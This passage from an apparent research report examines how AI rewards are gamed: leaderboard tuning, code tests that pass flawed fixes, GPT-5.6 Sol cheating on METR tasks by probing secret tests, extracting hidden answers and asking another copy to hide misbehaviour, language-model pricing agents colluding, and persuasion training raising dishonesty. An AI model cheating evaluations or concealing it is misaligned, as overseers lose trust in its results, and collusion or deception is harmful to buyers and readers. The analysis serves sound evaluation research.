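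Companies that test unreleased models on LMArena can also train on its data, because the site shares conversations with them. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would rate the models. ArenaHard scores closely track Arena scores for ordinary models, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that they would for a model trained on Arena data.

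### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The score put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the version on LMArena was not the one Meta had released to the public.

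LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder, the experimental version consistently gave longer answers in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called claims of cheating "simply not true".

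The released model was fairly capable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on a capabilities index of the 101 models that the research organisation was tracking at the time. The released model also didn't use the emoticons, so the voters' ranking misled users without making the product worse. The gap between the two versions, which placed second and 32nd with voters, suggests that adapting a model to voters can raise its rank far more than luck can, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

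Competition matters more directly for rankings than for return visits, because a high rank has value only if there are rivals to outrank. Singh and colleagues report that Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it on November 21. They think such quick changes are unlikely unless companies test several versions at once. The dates are good evidence that the race was close, but not of what either company changed in its models to win.

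### Rewarding code that passes its tests

Programmers have long written tests, which are small programs that run code and check the result. AI developers now use such checks as rewards, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts the same task several times, a computer runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common training method pushes the model towards each passing attempt with strength 0.75 and away from each failing one with strength 0.25. Both passing attempts get the same push, even if one is ten tidy lines and the other is eighty tangled ones.

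Automatic tests have a clear advantage over user ratings because flattery can't raise a model's score, every model is tested the same way, and the tests cost very little to run. Their omissions are easiest to see in benchmarks that use them to grade code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

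Missing documentation and untidy formatting were about as common in the 11 attempts that failed the tests as in those that passed. By the covariance formula from the discussion of bonuses, a reward unrelated to documentation should leave documentation roughly unchanged, however strong the reward. The tests seem to have neither rewarded nor penalized these faults, although 15 attempts are far too few to be sure.

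METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with 296 changes written by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems based on real faults in open-source software. Four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. To adjust for this, METR counted a model's approval rate of 34% as 50%.

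After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or broke other parts of the program. The Decoder stresses that many didn't fix the fault at all, which the tests were supposed to check.

METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had only one try, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after a maintainer commented on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

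### Tests that fail good code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

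OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the share of flawed problems is lower across the whole benchmark. But even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit also found that every model OpenAI tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from a software package's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. A developer that trained a model on tests like these would reward it for remembering or guessing what the tests contain, as well as for fixing bugs.

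OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

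### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

The tests in these audits were faulty, but a model can also cheat on a sound test. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

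The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a figure of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

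An automatic check that looks only at the final answer would use the last row of the table. If a model finds such a trick during training and nobody notices, it earns the full reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. Sol may have learned to cheat this way, but METR didn't trace the behaviour to its training, and thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

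Penalising a model when people catch it cheating could teach it to hide the cheating, as the factories and advisers in Christiano's 2021 story learned to hide fraud. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if future models appeared to cheat much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

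### Real gains and buyers who read the code

Supporters of automatic checks can reply that training on them has made models much better at programming, and that customers will not keep paying for bad code. The first claim is well supported. Even in METR's small 2025 study, the model often got the main function right. METR estimated that the changes that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

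Maintainers' approval rates also rose from the older models to the newer ones in the 2026 study. They may have risen nearly 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. If the comparison includes only models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference shrinks to about 4 points a year, which could easily be chance. The tests therefore overstated how good the models were but correctly showed that they were improving.

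Customers can also notice the problem more easily than users of a flattering chatbot can, because a programmer who reads the code can see that it has no documentation. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. We would expect this if customers had complained, but Anthropic could have had other reasons.

The argument is weaker for faults that take months to appear, such as code that works today but is hard to change later, and for customers who no longer read what the model writes. Even close observers can misjudge how much a model helps. An earlier METR trial found that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though METR and other experts had expected them to work faster, based on test scores.

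### What it costs to ask a reviewer

The maintainers' judgements show that adequate feedback on code often exists. Developers use tests instead mainly because maintainers' reviews are expensive and hard to scale, and a company without rivals would face the same cost.

OpenAI's benchmarks give some idea of how expensive careful evaluation is. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems. That came to about ten reviews for every problem it kept, and many flaws still got through. For another evaluation, GDPval, OpenAI has specialists write private tasks and trained reviewers judge the whole answer, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

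Training needs far more judgements than evaluation. Suppose a developer wants to grade a million attempts. At one cent per attempt, running tests would cost $10,000. Paying engineers $60 an hour to spend 20 minutes on each attempt would cost $20 million. A cheaper alternative to engineers is an AI judge that scores each attempt against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, such as whether the documentation is complete, with points for each. At five cents per attempt, this would cost $50,000.

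METR considers it an open question how well AI judges can replace automatic checks on work that is partly a matter of taste. If they do it well, the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may be temporary. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is mildly encouraging. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, found most of the same kinds of problem as human engineers. But the engineers identified inadequate tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. This is a bad fault for an AI judge to miss, because tests that check too little reward unfinished work.

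A model can learn to exploit an AI judge, just as it can a reward model. A developer could guard against this by having engineers review one attempt in a hundred and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. At the same invented prices, this would add $200,000, which is four times the cost of the judge but 1% of the cost of having engineers review every attempt.

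## Experiments with competing AI agents, 2020 to 2026

A company's records rarely show whether competition caused a bad reward, because rivals, advertisers and costs all put pressure on the company at once. In an experiment, researchers can choose the reward and the rivals. The simplest experiments are about prices. Each seller uses a program to set its prices, and the program's reward is the seller's profit. This reward is exactly what the owner wants, but it can still leave buyers worse off.

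### Learning not to undercut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had two programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how much long-run profit each price $p$ will bring in each situation $s$, such as after a rival's price cut. When it has charged a price and earned a profit $\pi$, it updates the estimate:

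$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the weight on future profit and $\alpha$ is how quickly the program revises its estimates. The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market, scaled up to 100 potential customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the first seller sells

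$$q_1=\frac{100\,e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units, where the 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy nothing. If each seller did its best in a single round, both would charge 1.47, which we call the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93. We can work out the profits per round from the formula:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
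|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The first seller gains 7.4 in the round when it undercuts the second. But if the second seller responds with a price war that takes both down to 1.47, each round of the war costs the first seller 11.5, so one round more than cancels the gain.

The Q-learning programs learned to behave similarly. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how they responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then slowly returned to high ones. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because the sellers keep prices high without an agreement. The monopoly price is nearly a third higher than the competitive price, and it reduces the number of customers who buy from 94 to 73 out of 100.

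This is a spillover, since the rewards suit the owners but harm buyers. However, buyers lose because the programs learn to compete less. Competition itself doesn't cause the harm, since a monopolist would charge 1.93 from the start.

Some researchers doubt that the programs learned to punish price cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who argue that high prices can also result when a program stops experimenting before it discovers that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning can settle on stable high prices that may not be in each seller's interest. Buyers pay the same either way, but high prices that result from a mistake may not last as long, because a seller can earn more by switching to a better program.

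But better programs may not bring prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, one seller uses any of many sensible learning rules that in the long run earn about as much as the best fixed price would. If its rival then works out a good response to that rule, prices end up above the competitive level, even though neither seller threatens the other.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) looked for such effects at German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

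This difference suggests that the software did more than help stations predict demand, since better predictions should have helped a station whatever its rival used. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, so places where both rivals adopted it may have differed in other ways. The margins also don't show whether the software learned to avoid price wars by itself. A programmer could get a similar result with a rule that instantly matches any price cut, which would make undercutting pointless.

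Besides the German study, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites several others from real markets that link pricing algorithms to higher prices, including one on American apartment rents.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it, so Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would also keep prices high. They put two GPT-4 agents in the market for 300 rounds and asked each, in everyday language, to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the prices and its own results from the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. It didn't know the demand formula, couldn't send messages and had no instructions to cooperate with its rival.

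The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. They ended the first by telling the agent not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

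A shopkeeper could write either prompt without intending to fix prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether such a prompt would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. A careful shopkeeper could therefore check the prompt this way and still overcharge customers.

The agents' notes give some idea of why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars and had the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of 0.039. Substituting a plan to undercut the rival lowered them by about the same amount. So the notes affected prices, but by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

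In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 still overcharged, but less than GPT-4 had.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 that found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The prompt's wording again affected prices, but the claim that both prompts lead to overcharging did not hold for this model.

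Something similar can happen when sellers choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), pairs of models chose how much of two goods to produce, and they divided the market. Lee explains that each model withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply. This is efficient in that it lowers production costs, but it leaves buyers of each good with only one seller.

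### More sellers and different models

Garra also added a third seller, which charged random prices around 1.47. With the first prompt, the two agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.38 for the three-seller market. None of the seven runs stayed above 1.38.

Two other changes lowered prices without changing the number of sellers. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price to 1.58. A penalty that grew the longer the agents overcharged, deducted from the profits they saw, lowered it to 1.51. The agents didn't know about the penalty rule. Changing the reward seems to have worked better than changing the instructions, though with seven runs per prompt the difference is uncertain.

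The random seller never learned to keep prices high, so it helped buyers more than a typical competitor would. In Lee's experiment, all four sellers were language models. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit for that round by about 70%, so high prices should be hard to maintain.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The following table shows the results when all four sellers used the same model. The last column shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers achieved, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

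| Company | Model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | none |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level, which was bad for buyers and drove away so many customers that the sellers gained nothing either.

So having four sellers doesn't guarantee low prices. But Lee didn't run the same models with two or three sellers, so the experiment can't show how much each extra rival lowers prices. Mixing different models made no clear difference to collusion on average. Markets with Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the models in them, and markets with Claude were less collusive than expected. The market with one seller running each model was significantly less collusive than the average market with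 four sellers running the same model.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, and the others took its customers by charging a few cents less. A seller that chose its model by profit might therefore switch to DeepSeek. If all four switched, the gain from collusion would fall to 24%, and competition over which model to use would have helped buyers. Lee didn't test this, and the companies' more capable models might behave differently.

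High prices can also fall when some sellers are more patient than others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent that considered future profit planned to avoid a price war, but one that considered only the short term planned to undercut its rival, which made high prices harder to maintain.

### When the agents can talk

Real businesses can do more than watch each other's prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run simulated vending-machine businesses in a test called Vending-Bench. Fish and colleagues report that in one of the company's experiments, published in a 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6, the models could communicate by means other than prices and did so to collude.

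Agents that collude by sending each other messages are closer to an ordinary cartel than agents that collude only through prices. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, so messages could give a court evidence that prices alone don't. A ban on messages would remove one way to collude, but the owners' reward would still be profit, and agents could still learn to collude through prices.

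### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to persuade people and measured whether the models became less honest. Experiments with pricing agents can't test this, because those agents can overcharge buyers but can't lie to them.

In the experiment's three tasks, a model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instructed it to stay faithful to the source each time. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

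The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each training item, each model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each of whom chose a draft. One method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trained the model to imitate the draft that most of them preferred. The other, *text feedback*, did the same and also trained it to predict what the 20 people thought of the drafts.

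El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. The following table shows how often the audience chose the trained model, with 50% meaning no improvement:

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
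| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for five kinds of harm. It found the following shares of harmful texts:

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
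| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Eighteen of the 20 results got worse after training. The exceptions were Llama's two results for disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular.

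### How large is the harm?

The abstract gives the increases as percentages of the original rates, which makes small changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from roughly 9 to 15 misleading pitches out of 1,024. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Qwen's sales also barely increased.

The largest increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49. Chance in the choice of test items is unlikely to explain this. Llama's drop from about 80 posts to 57 is less certain but too large to ignore. El and Zou averaged three rounds of checking, but these show only how consistently GPT-4o judged the texts, not whether retraining the models would give the same result.

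The abstract also combines gains and harms from different versions of the models. El and Zou kept these combinations in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

| Claim in the abstract | Where the gain comes from | Where the harm comes from | Harm in the version with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 5.7% more deceptive marketing |
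| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.2% more disinformation, 8.5% more populism |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | the same |

With the correct pairs, the harm still rises in each case, but the sales example is much weaker. Also, the "6.3% more sales" figure refers to a gain of 6.3 percentage points over an even split. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't increase.

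Some checks measured less than the names of the harms suggest. A text counted as "disinformation" if it contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in its source. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths and the model wrote 80. This check would miss a false claim without a number and flag a true number taken from elsewhere. A text counted as "populism" if it contained phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate could use honestly.

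Human reviewers checked 20 texts for each kind of harm and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 18 of them, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. This is reassuring for common harms but less so for rare ones. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 200, those errors would make up about half of Qwen's original misrepresentation rate. Reviewing ten pitches that GPT-4o had cleared isn't enough to rule this out.

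El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The evidence is therefore strongest for misrepresentation and populism, which increased with both audiences.

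### The check with real people

Simulated customers might like things that real people don't, so El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The 925 choices were probably not independent, because they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, and people looking at the same pair will often agree. If the correlation between their answers to a pair is 0.1, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points, the figure for independent choices, to about 2.7. The result is still more than two standard errors above 50%, so the gain in persuasion is probably real for these products.

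The check doesn't show that dishonesty caused the gain. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of the pitches, so they could have become more persuasive by being livelier. The participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice made-up claims and punish them, for example by returning a watch case that turned out not to be silicone.

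### Was it competition?

El and Zou describe their results as evidence that market competition makes models less honest, but during training, each draft competed only against another draft by the same model. There was no second company, and no rival model learned to respond. A monopolist testing two advertisements for its only product could train its model the same way.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on an audience's approval, as in the work on user feedback by Williams and colleagues. It is also a clear case of substitution, because the developer trained only on the simulated customers' choices. The customers saw only the two pitches and couldn't check them against the product description, but the developer had the description and a model that could make the comparison.

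Competition could still explain why a company would train a model this way, and it could make the training go further. To test this, researchers could train one group of models against their own drafts and other groups against one, two or five rivals that also keep learning. They would also need to let customers buy nothing, so that a seller without rivals could still lose a sale. If dishonesty increased with the number of rivals, that would support El and Zou's explanation. Dishonesty could also decrease if customers could check the claims and buy from a more honest seller.

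## Economic models of whether competition corrects bad rewards, 2023 to 2026

El and Zou's experiment couldn't show whether more rivals would have made their AI models less honest. Economists and computer scientists have studied such questions with mathematical models, in which they can add a rival and change nothing else. They reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about what buyers can see and about each AI system's objective.

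### Better predictions for fewer people

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) starts with a case that should suit competition, because users can tell which provider is right for them. Each provider chooses a rule for predicting what a user wants and tries to attract as many users as possible. Users pick at random among the providers that predict correctly for them, or among all providers if none does.

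Their example has three providers, which we recast as music services that each play a new user either jazz or rock. At first, the services know only that 60% of users want jazz and 40% want rock. If all three played jazz, each would get a third of the users, but a service that switched to rock would get 40%. So two services play jazz, one plays rock, and every user can find the music they want.

The services then learn which of two equally large groups each user belongs to. In the first group, 60% want rock and 40% want jazz, so the services still offer both. In the second group, 80% want jazz. A service that played rock to this group would win only 20% of it, less than the third it gets by playing jazz, so all three play jazz. The group's rock fans, who make up a tenth of all users, can't get rock from any service.

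The following table shows the share of users who get the wrong music. We added the column for six services.

| What the services know | One service | Three services | Six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual users | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Each user's group | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Better information helps users when there is only one service but harms them when three compete, because it makes the services more alike. In general, when $m$ services are equally popular, a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of its group will be served by at least one of them if $\alpha>1/m$ and by none if $\alpha<1/m$. The share of users with no good option is therefore the share who are in the minority of a group where $\alpha<1/m$.

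This result is about the effect of better predictors and doesn't show that monopoly is better. In the example, with the same information, three services fail fewer users than one does, and six fail none. Market share is also a fairly good reward here, because users can try several services to find out which suits them, so it roughly measures what they want. It wouldn't do so if services attracted users by flattering them.

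Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of effect in simulations with 50,000 real images, each representing a user. The providers built their predictors on features from older image-recognition networks. In a task with two classes of image, a single provider would make fewer errors with features from ResNet50 than with those from the older AlexNet. But when five or eight providers competed, users did better if the providers used AlexNet. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the number of rivals.

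All the providers in the economic model use the same features, like companies that each adapt the same general-purpose AI model. They can't compete on price or collect better data than their rivals. They also only do classification, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to systems that write text.

### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition may also help users when every provider has the wrong goal. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts, and who can consult several AI systems that know more. Each system has its own preferences about what the user does. The user can do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned system if a weighted average of the systems' preferences comes close to the user's own.

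Mathematically, let $u(a,y)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be its value to AI system $i$. The condition is that there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative, and a constant $c$ for which

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action and every state of the facts, where $\varepsilon$ is a small error. The set of all weighted averages of some points is called their *convex hull*. With two points it is the line between them, and with three it is a triangle.

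Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems owned by drug companies. Each system's goal is to help patients but also to get the doctor to prescribe its owner's drug. In our own numerical example, there are two companies, A and B, and two types of patient, and each system adds 0.4 to the value of its owner's drug.

| Patient and prescription | Benefit to the patient | Value to A's system | Value to B's system | Average of the two |
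|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, drug A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Type 1, drug B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Type 2, drug A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Type 2, drug B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A's system prefers drug A for every patient, and B's prefers drug B. But the average of the two is always 0.2 more than the benefit to the patient, so it ranks the drugs correctly. The condition holds with weights of one half and a constant of −0.2.

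The doctor doesn't have to calculate this average. Suppose the two types are equally common, only the AI systems can tell them apart, and neither system reveals a patient's type. If the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, B's system gets an average of 0.5. If B's system reveals each patient's type, the doctor prescribes the right drug to each patient and B's system gets 0.8, so it has an incentive to reveal the types. A's system would have the same incentive if the doctor always prescribed drug B.

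The general argument is similar. If the user does worse than they would with an aligned system, the weighted average of the AI systems' values is also lower than it could be. At least one system must therefore be doing worse than it could, and it can gain by telling the user everything.

This argument requires that one system could tell the user enough to identify the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a result for users who don't behave strategically and sometimes choose a slightly worse action, provided that an aligned system could teach them roughly how good each action is. In a third version, the user tests every system to find which would serve her best on average, then uses only that one. This version needs no further assumptions about the facts and is the most like choosing a subscription.

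### Where the averages fail

The condition can fail even in the drug example if nobody sells one of the options. Suppose a type 1 patient would do best with rest, which has a benefit of 0.7. Neither system adds a bonus for rest, so rest's average value stays at 0.7, below drug A's 0.8. With equal weights, no constant brings the error below 0.1.

The condition also fails if all the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose one chatbot's goal is the user's benefit plus 0.3 times engagement, and another's is the user's benefit plus 0.1 times engagement. Any weighted average of the two includes between 0.1 and 0.3 times engagement. Adding a third chatbot whose goal also gives engagement a positive weight wouldn't help. The user would need a provider that gave engagement no weight, or one that wanted people to use its product less.

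This is a serious limitation for consumer chatbots, since advertising and subscriptions both give companies a reason to want people to come back. Different companies' political biases are more likely to cancel out. The result is also promising for random training errors. If 100 developers aim at the user's goals and miss independently, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one developer's error, though averaging doesn't reduce any error they all share.

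Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect AI systems can closely match a person's values. In one experiment, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood for a person's values, and then under 100 reworded versions that stood for imperfect AI systems. They also used people's film ratings and answers to opinion polls. In each case, the best weighted average matched the person substantially better than the best single system did.

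The weighted average can't do worse than the best single system, because all the weight can go on that system, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The reworded prompts were also meant to keep the original meaning, so they are a fair test of random errors but not of a bias that every company has a commercial reason to share.

The theory also makes a strong assumption about users, that they know how each system will behave or can measure how well it serves them. A user who judged the systems by how good their answers felt might choose the most flattering one.

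### An agent with two goals

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms that use AI agents rather than firms that develop them. For example, a software firm gives an agent computing capacity to write useful software. The agent can divert some of it to raising a proxy score, for instance by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score. The firm's owner cares only about profit but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

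If the agent diverts an amount $b$, the score is worth $\psi\log(1+b/b_0)$ to it. Here $\psi$ is how much the agent cares about the score, and $b_0$ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The agent diverts capacity until a little more would cost it as much in profit as it gains in score:

$$m\,\Pi'=\frac{\psi}{b_0+b}.$$

The left side is the marginal profit from useful work, $\Pi'$, multiplied by $m$, the share of profit that the firm expects to keep. That share is below 1 because a disaster may hit all firms at once. For instance, if the chance of a disaster is 40% and firms would keep half their income in one, $m$ is 0.8.

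The following numbers are ours, with $\psi=1$ and $b_0=0.2$:

| Situation | $m$ | $\Pi'$ | Diverted capacity $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Shared risk, prices unchanged | 0.8 | 2 | 0.425 |
| Shared risk, after prices change | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

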